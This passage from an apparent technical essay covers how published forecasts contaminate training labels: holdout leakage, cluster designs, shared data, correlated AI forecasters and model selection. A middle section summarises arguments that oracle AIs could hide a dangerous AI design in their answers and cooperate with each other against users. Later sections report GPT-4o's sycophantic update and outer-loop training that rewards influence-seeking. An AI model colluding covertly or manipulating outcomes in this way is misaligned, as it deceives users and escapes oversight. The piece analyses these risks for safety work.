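If the newspaper withholds its forecasts about some banks, those banks give clean labels only if its published forecasts about other banks don't affect them. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one case changes the outcome of another. Experimenters usually assume there is none, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), and every holdout described so far relies on there being none.

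Interference can reach a holdout by three routes:

- A doctor who has used the ASPRE score for years notices that women with certain scan results nearly always score high. When a woman in the holdout has the same results, the doctor prescribes aspirin without needing the score.
- The newspaper withholds its forecast for Northgate but publishes a 60% risk of a run on another bank that lent to the same property developers. Northgate's depositors draw their own conclusions.
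- A clinic that uses scores refers a patient to a clinic in the holdout, and the referral letter mentions the score.

The holdout's own log would show all three cases as withheld.

### The size of the error

If a share c of the holdout is in fact exposed, its average outcome is

(1 − c)f + cg,

which differs from f by c(g − f). Take the hospital patients with f = 0.50 and g = 0.30. If a fifth of the holdout is exposed, its event rate is 0.46, which is 4 points too low. With 156 labels the sampling error is also 4 points. Beyond that number leakage is the larger error, and more data doesn't remove it. With 10,000 labels the sampling error is half a point, but the estimate is still 4 points too low.

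The closest evidence for a realistic value of c comes from therapy trials. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 articles on mental health trials. Typically, about one in eight people in the control group had received the treatment being tested, mostly because clinicians treated both groups or because clinicians or participants talked to each other. If the risk score leaked at the same rate, which it may not, the hospital's estimate would be 2.5 points too low.

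The formula also assumes that leaks reach typical patients. In an earlier example, doctors looked up the withheld scores of 100 out of 1,000 patients. They chose patients they were worried about, and the estimate fell by 3.5 points. If they had chosen at random, it would have fallen by 2.5 points.

A hospital that knew c could calculate f from the holdout's average, m, using f = (m − cg)/(1 − c). With m = 0.46, g = 0.30 and c = 0.2, this gives the correct value of 0.50. Guessing that c is 0.1 would give 0.478, and guessing 0.3 would give 0.529. The hospital will usually have to guess, because c consists of exposure that wasn't logged.

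Even so, a leaky holdout is much better than none. If doctors treat each patient with probability r, where r is the patient's score, each retraining on the leaky holdout changes the score to 0.5 − 0.4cr. With c = 0.2, the score settles at 0.463, compared with 0.357 under naive retraining.

Leakage can also change which forecast scores best if the withheld forecast itself gets out. With a fifth of the newspaper's withheld forecasts exposed, the best-scoring forecast is 0.265, although the risk is 0.30 when the forecast goes unread. This distortion doesn't arise when a doctor only remembers other patients' scores, because the withheld score can't affect its own label.

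### Do doctors and judges carry lessons over?

There is little evidence, and it is mixed. In *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare*, the same 15 physicians treated patients with and without computerized reminders. The researchers presumed that the physicians had learned from the reminders, which would have made the measured benefit too small.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested for such learning. The alerts prompted doctors to reconsider certain drugs for patients with acute kidney injury. If doctors had applied the lesson to patients without alerts, the gap between the two groups should have narrowed over time. The gap did not change significantly with how long a hospital had used the alerts (p = 0.51) or how many a doctor had already seen (p = 0.48). This is mildly reassuring, but p-values alone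 don't show how much learning the tests could have missed.

In the Dane County bail trial, Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many people's risk scores had been shown on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of such an effect over 274 dates (p = 0.71). But in their simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

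Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that the test can't detect influence that depends on the overall share of cases with scores. The test reshuffles which earlier cases had scores but keeps that share at about half, so a judge whose habits depend on the share would behave the same way after every reshuffle.

Their own model mostly concerns a different effect. In it, judges can take recommendations more seriously when they see them more often, while decisions in cases without a score don't change. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants given cash bail by 20 points, and that a judge follows a recommendation with probability 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with scores. The measured effect is then 10 points if the court shows scores in half the cases and 14 points if it shows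 them in all cases.

In this model the predictor doesn't influence the withheld cases, but g depends on the size of the holdout. A trial that hides half the scores would therefore misjudge the effect of releasing all of them. A 5% holdout would give 13.6 points, which is close to the full-release effect. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less as high-risk warnings accumulate, and in that case the error is in the opposite direction.

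### Linked events

Random withholding works especially badly when events are linked. Suppose each bank has three others whose troubles would alarm its depositors, and the newspaper withholds each forecast independently with probability 0.05. When it withholds Northgate's, the chance that it also withholds all three related forecasts is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Nearly every bank in the holdout therefore has at least one related bank whose forecast was published. If those published forecasts raise a bank's risk of a run from 0.30 to 0.32, the holdout estimate will be 0.32 no matter how many labels the newspaper collects.

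Links can also push the holdout's event rate above f. If a hospital has few specialist appointments and gives them to patients with high scores, patients without scores wait longer than they would have before the score existed. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) cites studies of online experiments in which the bias from interference could be as large as the effect.

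### Withholding from whole hospitals or topics

The usual remedy is cluster randomization. Health services could use the cluster sampling described earlier, and the newspaper could withhold all its forecasts about a randomly chosen set of related banks. This assumes that influence does not spread between groups.

Clustering costs precision because outcomes within a group tend to resemble each other. With m cases per group and an intraclass correlation ρ (the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups), the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

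1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45. A holdout of 2,500 patients from 50 hospitals then gives about the same precision as 725 independently chosen patients, and the standard error rises from 1 point to 1.9. Adding patients at the same 50 hospitals can never give more precision than 50/0.05 = 1,000 independent patients would. A single hospital's rate would typically differ from the overall rate by 11 points, however many patients it treated.

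The table compares the mean squared errors for f = 0.50 and g = 0.30 to help readers judge whether the loss is worth accepting. It assumes that clustering stops all leakage.

| Share exposed if chance picks patients | Bias | Labels beyond which bias exceeds sampling error | Labels beyond which whole hospitals do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 2,500 | 6,125 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 points | 400 | 980 |
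| 20% | 4 points | 156 | 383 |

Clinical researchers are often more reluctant to randomise by cluster. The protocol of a surgical trial, *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, notes that a trial can tolerate substantial contamination before clustering reduces the number of patients needed. In *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015) predict that clustering is worthwhile only when contamination is high, intraclass correlation is modest and clusters are small.

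The advice to enroll more patients instead of randomizing by cluster is sound for detecting a difference between two treatments. Leakage of 20% shrinks a 20-point difference to 16, and a trial can make up for that by enrolling about 1.6 (1/0.8²) times as many patients. Randomizing by cluster would require 3.45 times as many, so it saves patients only if leakage exceeds 46%. But a training label must give the right level of risk, and extra patients don't correct a level that is too low.

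*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomizing at the lowest level that keeps contamination acceptable, such as wards instead of hospitals. All these calculations are for an average risk. Chislett and colleagues say it is an open problem how large clustered and individual holdouts must be for retraining a model.

### Buffers, separate staff and placebo scores

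If influence crosses the edge of a group, operators can add a buffer of cases that receive no predictions and supply no training labels. Suppose a health service withholds scores in a square block of 25 districts and uses labels only from the 9 that don't border a district with scores. It then discards 64% of the block's labels, even though patients in the discarded districts also went without scores. A buffer works only if influence fades within its width, which is plausible for gossip between neighboring clinics but not for a story on national radio.

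A French blood-pressure trial reported in *Effects of a multifaceted intervention on cardiovascular risk factors* randomized regional colleges of family doctors instead of individual doctors, to keep the two groups geographically and professionally apart.

Another remedy is to assign each doctor permanently to one group. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that randomized 79 anesthesia physicians, who treated more than 12,000 surgical patients. Sharing information or patients between doctors would partly defeat the purpose of this design. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, the protocol of a trial that randomized family doctors, warns of both risks.

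Separate staffing also works only if doctors in the holdout group haven't already learned from the score. In a follow-up study of the same anesthesia model, 34 of the 42 attending physicians had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results. Kappen and colleagues think this may have influenced their prescribing. This is a serious problem for the ASPRE design because doctors have had years to learn how the current version behaves by the time the hospital draws each holdout. Keeping the same doctors away from every version would avoid this, but their patients would then bear the whole burden of supplying labels.

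The family-doctor protocol also warns that if alerts are shown for only some patients, a doctor who is used to them may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong. The patient could then get less care than before the system existed, and the label would no longer show f.

A placebo score would hide the missing score by showing doctors an uninformative number, such as the average risk, for every holdout patient. But this estimates f only if doctors ignore the number. If they treat patients with a probability equal to the score, a placebo of 0.50 produces the same event rate, 0.30, as a real score of 0.50. The placebo would also mislead doctors about individual patients. A plain notice that the hospital has withheld the score at random is safer, although it can't make doctors forget what they learned from earlier scores.

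### When two models learn from the same data

Interference can also occur through shared training data. Online platforms often compare two recommendation algorithms by giving each to a random share of users, while both algorithms keep learning from everybody's clicks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

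Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated users' uptake of an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. They also analyzed a real test that assigned whole countries to either an old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Viewers in countries that kept the old algorithm also watched more recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of viewers in countries that got the new one. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, but it fits their explanation that the old algorithm had learned from the other countries' viewing.

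Si tested possible remedies on a simulated video platform, running 100 tests of 1.28 million users each. The two versions differed slightly in how much weight they gave to whether users would finish a video. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, in the estimated effect on the share of short videos.

| Training during the test | Bias, half of users on new version | Spread between tests | Bias, 20% on new version | Spread between tests |
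|---|---|---|---|---|
| On everybody's data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| None | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| On each version's own data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| On weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The weighted method trains an extra model to estimate the probability that each record came from each version's users, and weights the record accordingly. Keeping the data separate nearly removed the bias when the groups were equal in size, but not when one version was trained on data from only a fifth of the users.

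Separate data also made the results look more certain than they were. When Si compared two identical versions, this method reported a significant difference in the share of short videos in 94% of tests, and weighting did so in 45%. The intended rate was 5%. The same model's errors affect all users of a version, so those users provide less information than the same number of independent users would.

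When two algorithms share data during a test, the worse one can even win. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyzes a greedy algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that tries other options, its losses stay below a constant, while the other algorithm takes the losses from experimenting. The greedy algorithm then wins the test, though it would do badly if the company used it for everyone. The test still picks the better algorithm when the worse one's fault is experimenting too much.

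Li and colleagues suggest that companies track overall results as they expand a test. If those results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, the comparison is probably backwards.

A hospital could make the same mistake by comparing a score trained on the holdout with a naively retrained one while both learn from the same pool of records. The naive score would benefit from the holdout's clean labels, so it would look better than it would if the hospital adopted it and ended the holdout.

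### Where no clean group can exist

A national election has a single result, and almost any voter can hear about a published forecast, so withholding the forecast from half the country wouldn't produce a clean label. Market prices have the same problem, because a trader who never saw the forecast still trades at a price moved by people who had. One widely read economic forecast could also affect every related question in the holdout.

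The newspaper could still withhold a forecast from everyone. But if it did this for one national election in twenty, and the country voted every four years, it would get one clean label every 80 years on average.

For questions that recur quickly, such as weekly price movements, a predictor could publish forecasts in some weeks and withhold them in others. Experimenters call this a switchback design. It assumes that the effect of one week's forecast is gone by the next silent week. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it under the next, so it is unclear which algorithm led to the purchase. Leaving a gap after each published forecast would help, but it would produce fewer labels, and a long-running market trend could outlast any practical gap.

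When none of this is feasible, the operators must decide whether to use exposed labels. With 20 past elections, the standard error of an estimated rate is about 11 percentage points. If published forecasts had shifted that rate by 4 points, discarding the elections would lose more accuracy than it saved, so keeping them is defensible for a model that only fits past results. Keeping them is much harder to defend if the operators release forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well, because that would reward the model for influencing outcomes.

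## Leakage through copies and other predictors

Even if the newspaper hides its forecast for Northgate Bank from every reader, the label can still be contaminated if another program publishes nearly the same number. That program might be a copy licensed by a brokerage, an older version still running in a phone app, or a model that another company distilled from the newspaper's by training it to imitate the original's outputs. The newspaper's log lists the forecast as withheld, but depositors have seen 0.30 in the brokerage's app, so the risk of a run is 0.34. The scoring problem also returns, because a forecast of 0 or 1 again gets the best score if every copy gives it.

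Related models can be very hard to tell apart. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, the average pair of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97%. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. A developer looking for relatives of its own model therefore can't rely on what other companies disclose.

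The newspaper can handle the copies it controls by making one draw per event instead of one per model. If the draw selects Northgate, the newspaper withholds the forecast from every version, app and paying customer. It can't impose this on a company that distilled the model without asking.

An unrelated forecaster is less of a problem. Suppose a rival publishes a fixed 0.30 for these banks. The newspaper's model learns 0.34 from its withheld cases and stays at 0.34, which is the correct risk when only the rival publishes. The rival is part of the background, like ordinary care in the hospital example. But if the rival also retrains on what happens to the banks, the two models can raise each other's forecasts.

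### Oracles that learn from each other

A participant in a 2019 online discussion of counterfactual oracles pointed out that oracles could learn from one another's influence even if every developer followed the design correctly. When one developer erases an answer, people still read other oracles' answers to the same question, unless the developers coordinate their random draws.

Suppose two newspapers each withhold 5% of their forecasts independently, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. When the first newspaper withholds its forecast, the second still publishes its own, q, in 95% of cases. The first model's training labels therefore have an average of

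0.95(0.1 + 0.8q) + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.11 + 0.76q.

If both models start at the correct unread risk of 0.30, their estimates rise to 0.338, 0.367 and 0.389 over the first three rounds of training and eventually settle at 0.458. With naive retraining they would settle at 0.5, so withholding removes only about a fifth of the error.

When there are more predictors, withholding one predictor's forecast removes hardly any of their combined influence. In the bank-run example with self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, five models that all started above 0.6 would end up at about 0.9 and keep one another there. Each would look well calibrated on its own withheld cases because the other four forecasts would still frighten depositors, so no developer could find the mistake by checking its own labels.

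### One draw for every developer

If five predictors each independently withhold a forecast with probability 0.05, the chance that all five withhold their forecasts on the same question is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If one shared random draw decides for all five, the chance is 5 in 100.

| Arrangement | Chance that all five are silent | Expected number per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent draws | 0.00003% | 0.003 |
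| Three share a draw, two draw separately | 0.0125% | 1.25 |
| All five share a draw | 5% | 500 |
| Four share a draw, the fifth always publishes | 0 | 0 |

If developers chose independently which forecasts to withhold, then at 10,000 questions a year they would all withhold their forecasts on the same question about once every 320 years. For all of them to withhold forecasts on the same 5% of questions without coordinating, each would have to withhold 55% of its forecasts.

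To share a draw, rival firms would have to agree on a list of events, since they may word their questions differently. Each firm would also have to fix its forecasts before the draw and publish nothing until afterwards. The firms could combine a public random number, released at a set time, with each event's identifier, so that everyone could compute which forecasts to withhold. They would then have to stay silent about those events until the outcomes were known, which could take months.

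Firms would have a strong commercial incentive to break the agreement, because a firm that sells a forecast the others withhold has the only one on the market. Auditors could test for this by asking each service about events whose forecasts should be withheld, though they might miss forecasts sold privately. Competition regulators might also object to rivals agreeing on what not to sell.

Open-weight models are harder still to handle, because anyone can download one and run it privately. The developer can't erase or log a private copy's answers, and the copy keeps working after the developer has replaced the model. A shared draw could bind companies that host the model but not everyone who has the file. The developer's labels safest from its own model's influence are therefore those for events that ended before the release.

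An agreement that leaves out some predictors could still be useful if those predictors reach few of the people whose actions affect the outcome. If their forecasts affect one in ten of the banks in the holdout, the contamination formula for leaky holdouts gives an error of only 0.4 points.

### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

Ordinary curve fitting is enough to cause the drift between the two newspapers. Armstrong raised a more speculative danger in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, which argues that two very capable counterfactual oracles could cooperate against their users without exchanging a message.

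Suppose oracle A hides the design of a dangerous AI in the least significant part of its answer. If people read the answer and the AI gets built, it will arrange the world so that oracle B earns the highest possible reward. B's answer contains a similar design that benefits A. With ε = 0.05, people read B's answer in 95% of the cases where A gets a score, so A gains from B's design. Including its own design barely lowers A's score, because the design takes effect only when people read A's answer, and A isn't scored then. If each oracle expects the other to reason as it does, both may include the designs. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side's choice causes the other's.

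The only cost to A comes when the software erases both answers, since the hidden design makes A's answer slightly less accurate. If A gains G from B's design and loses L in accuracy, cooperation pays when

0.95G > 0.05L,

so it pays unless the loss is more than 19 times the gain. A shared draw would remove the gain entirely, because A would never be scored on a question where people had read B's answer. This holds only if every oracle involved takes part and each cares only about its score on the current question.

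For Armstrong, whether such oracles would cooperate would depend on how they make decisions, what rewards them and what precautions the operators take. He extends the argument to low-bandwidth oracles, which can give only very short answers, suggesting that many of them could each supply part of a design.

An obvious remedy is to build oracles that consider only what their own answers cause, since two such oracles would have no reason to trade. But Armstrong points out that a developer can't choose how other companies' oracles reason. If B commits to sending a dangerous design and A can detect this, A's best-scoring answer may become the dangerous one, because B's design will make that answer come true.

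Armstrong therefore proposes an oracle that reasons in two steps. It first assumes that it and anything that reasons identically will give a fixed default answer, and works out what the other oracles would do. It then picks the most accurate answer, treating their behavior as settled, so it has nothing to gain by offering them a trade. One weakness is that the oracle starts from a false assumption about its own output. An opponent could also exploit it by pretending to be committed to the dangerous answer. Armstrong warns that an oracle built this way would have an incentive to design a successor that reasons differently.

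A reply to the original post argues that the danger doesn't depend on trading. In its example, one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates the world without itself. In the crop oracle's simulation, the share-price forecasts contain the code of a dangerous AI, which takes over farming and makes the harvest figures spell out the same code. The crop oracle reports those figures as an accurate prediction. In the share-price oracle's simulation, the crop forecasts contain the code and the AI makes share prices spell it out, so each forecast is correct given the other.

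The reply suggests that each oracle should simulate a world in which every computation like its own outputs nothing. The other oracle would then be on its own in that world, which would end the circular dependence. Another commenter objected that this works only if the simulation includes the other oracle and its knowledge of the blank output. The proposer answered that the oracle could search its simulation for all computations like its own and delete their outputs, but conceded that such computations might be hard to define formally.

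These fixes are for systems that can model one another's reasoning in detail. A forecaster that outputs a whole-number percentage has only 101 possible answers, which leaves it little room to pursue a hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave to future work whether it holds when several interact. Freezing the dataset for each training run wouldn't stop a single LawZero predictor from drifting, and it wouldn't stop two from drifting as the newspapers' models do.

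### How alike are AI forecasts?

The most recent figures come from *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. Under the same conditions, the models' probabilities had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, two models with that correlation would typically differ by about 7 points. Averaging all seven models' forecasts gave a Brier score only 0.005 better than the average model's.

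Some of this agreement is expected, since competent forecasters who know the same teams should make similar forecasts. The models also use the same sources. With web access, their explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often than without it. The reason for the agreement hardly matters for leakage, because depositors react to a published number in the same way however the model produced it.

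Models' predictions vary more on less standardized questions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five models on 113 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made predictions close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while the predictions of Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting were less similar. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best five-forecast team lowered its score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, but leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

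*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' judgments are, because it compares errors rather than forecasts. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

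Copies of one model add even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on factual questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different model families. The formula for patients from one hospital also applies to correlated forecasters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families are worth about 2.2. Much of the similarity came from training on human preferences. In one 8-billion-parameter model, that stage raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80.

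*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that commercial forecasters are usually general-purpose models with added research tools, so those sold under different brands may be closely related. In its test, two rival services put the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development at 1% and 2.2%. A human expert estimated 5–10% for the first question, so close agreement isn't unique to machines.

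### AI forecasters on public platforms

A few years ago this problem would have been mostly hypothetical, because few people had reason to act on an AI forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 274 bots entered Metaculus's summer tournament, up from 173 in the spring. The ten best were statistically level with a team of professional forecasters.

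Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers, found that forecasting bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets tended to score higher (r = 0.34), though the result wasn't significant after correction for the number of features tested. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts in its spring tournament to stop bots from copying them. A developer with a holdout worries instead that other bots will copy its published forecasts and spread them to related questions.

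AI systems also trade on their forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on real-world events. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests language models by letting them trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade on events or to adjust their wider portfolios in response to prediction markets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Through such an agent, a forecast about a bank could affect the bank's share price even if no person reads it.

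The number of bots is a poor guide to how much AI forecasts move prices. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that many of Polymarket's most profitable accounts appear to be automated. But arbitrage traders, who can exploit inconsistent prices without predicting anything, made about $40 million there in a year.

Similar forecasts can improve a market. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices tracked fair value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models' agreement helped because the information they had in common was accurate. But labels computed from those prices would still contain the models' own influence.

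There is little direct evidence that AI forecasts have changed what people believe. Spiro looked for it in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the language models' answers, but no more than their general drift towards the correct outcome would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

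Researchers also haven't established how AI traders affect one another in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, found no study that measured herding among AI agents in live trading. It cites experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, and others in which they copied analysts' ratings they were shown. In one simulation it describes, a trading program that controlled social media posts learned to mislead another program that traded on sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

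Other public AI forecasts hardly matter for a football match, because they are unlikely to change the score. For bank runs and share prices, a developer should count a withheld forecast as exposed if other AI forecasts of the same event were public, at least until someone measures how much those forecasts affect the outcome. This rule might leave few clean labels for the events people most want forecast.

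## Model selection as a second route for influence

Even if the newspaper has dealt with leaks through readers, copies and rivals, and trains only on clean labels, it still has to choose which model to publish. Training usually produces many candidates, such as checkpoints saved at different stages of a run and versions with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). If the newspaper keeps the candidate whose published forecasts were most accurate, it is choosing based on exposed outcomes, and may select a model that scored well because its forecasts changed events.

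The same thing can happen after launch. The newspaper might show two versions to different readers in an A/B test and keep the more accurate one. Customers might subscribe to whichever forecaster has the best public record. Engineers might build the next version from a copy of the last winner. A provenance rule that covers only training data does not apply to any of these choices.

### Two models with the same forecasts

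Suppose two language models both forecast 0.10 for 500 quiet banks and 0.70 for 500 troubled ones. These forecasts exactly match the risk each bank would face if its forecast went unread. The models differ only in the note that the newspaper prints under each number. Depositors ignore model A's notes, but model B's vivid notes calm depositors at the quiet banks and frighten those at the troubled ones.

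| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at quiet banks | 10% | 5% |
| Runs at troubled banks | 70% | 90% |
| Runs per 1,000 banks | 400 | 475 |
| Brier loss on unread outcomes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier loss on published forecasts | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A newspaper that ranks the models by live accuracy picks B, whose notes cause 75 additional runs. No training label rewarded the vivid style, which may have appeared by chance. If next year's candidates are all variations on B, the newspaper will probably pick one with even more vivid notes. The effect doesn't build up this way if each year's candidates are trained from scratch on clean labels.

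Selecting models by live accuracy can also reject a model whose influence is useful. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. In one group, 90% die without the extra care and 20% die with it. A model that predicts 0.90, the correct risk if no one reads the prediction, gets all of them extra care, and its live Brier loss is 0.65 because most of them survive. A model that predicts exactly 0.70 gets none of them extra care, and its live loss is only 0.13. If the hospital kept the model with the lower live loss, 70 more patients per hundred in this group would die. On unread outcomes, the correct model has the lower loss, 0.09 compared with 0.13.

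*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that switching to a different measure of live performance doesn't solve this. In its example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with a poor predicted survival. Those patients have fast-growing tumors, which respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose half the patients have such tumors, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment but 20% without it. The other patients still get treatment, and 70% survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 after launch, while deaths rise from 45 to 55 per hundred patients. The paper also proves, in a simple setting, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if using it changed nothing. A hospital that kept only models that stayed well calibrated would be selecting models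 that make no difference to patients.

Companies do release models based on exposed users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. It began withdrawing the update within days. The A/B test helped the update get released, but it probably didn't create the problem, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward.

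*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated tests like this act as a form of evolution, in which the updates that keep users survive. It considers the selection pressure weak so far, because each test provides only one bit of selection, the choice of whether to release the update. By that measure, picking the best of 32 checkpoints provides five bits at once.

### Influence that appeared only with an outer loop

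Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the first experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They gave learners a way to make future rounds easier but do worse in the current one, and checked which training methods led the learners to use it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast for both is 0. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. The false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. If that variance is large enough, forecasting falsely lowers the total error in the long run.

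The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so it averages 0 if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The learner is myopic, meaning its training counts only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect.

With ordinary training, learners almost never gave up present reward for future reward in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, learners often gave up present reward for future reward, although each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before.

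One reason is that the outer loop compares scores at the end of an interval, which favors learners whose earlier actions made the last round easier. But cooperation also persisted when each interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five cooperating learners that each score 0:

1. One learner switches to defecting and scores 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another learner.
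2. In the next round, the copy scores 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector now scores −0.5.
3. The outer loop replaces the original with a copy of the copy, and the cycle repeats.

Defection never spreads to the other three learners. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation correlates with good scores even though it lowers the current score.

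This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. Although it counted only immediate reward, it settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when the researchers arranged the starting conditions to produce it, and otherwise the learner always defected.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment after every round, so the benefit of anything a learner does to its environment goes to the next occupant, a competitor. With swapping, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with one-round intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiments, no run with swapping ended with the learner mostly cooperating.

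Context swapping made no clear difference to audience drift on a simulated news site, where recommenders predicted which of ten types of article a user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more or less often depending on what the site showed them. Population-based training with 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the site's audience faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below 60% it caused less, perhaps because weak recommenders couldn't exploit the opportunity. The researchers think swapping doesn't suit this setting, because the audiences become more different from each other and the best predictions for one may be wrong for another.

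Krueger and colleagues designed these environments to reward influence, so the results show that selection can bring out influence-seeking, but not how often it does so in practice. Context swapping also wouldn't help with bank runs, because it removes the reward for influence whose benefits come later, while a published bank forecast affects the same outcome used to score it.

Later work has mostly extended the argument. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that a hyperparameter search scored on accumulated loss would select learning methods that also optimize the outcome, even when gradient training alone would settle on a self-consistent forecast. In the original bank-run example, the search would select a method whose forecasts drift to 0 or 1 over one whose forecasts settle at 0.5. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*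 applies similar reasoning to patterns of thought inside a model, predicting that selection will favor them to the extent that the actions they produce give them influence through deployment.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The results would be hard to interpret because the test was designed for learning methods, not finished models. A language model might cooperate because it imitates people who plan ahead. But if a model cooperated after myopic fine-tuning in the test environment, the author would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign.

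### Four sources of pressure

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to. Clean training labels work better against some of these than others.

The model may search for the forecast with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. If operators compute that score only on cases where the forecast is withheld, as with the counterfactual oracle, a forecast can't improve its score by influencing the outcome. This protection depends on the model optimizing that score rather than some other objective it picked up in training.

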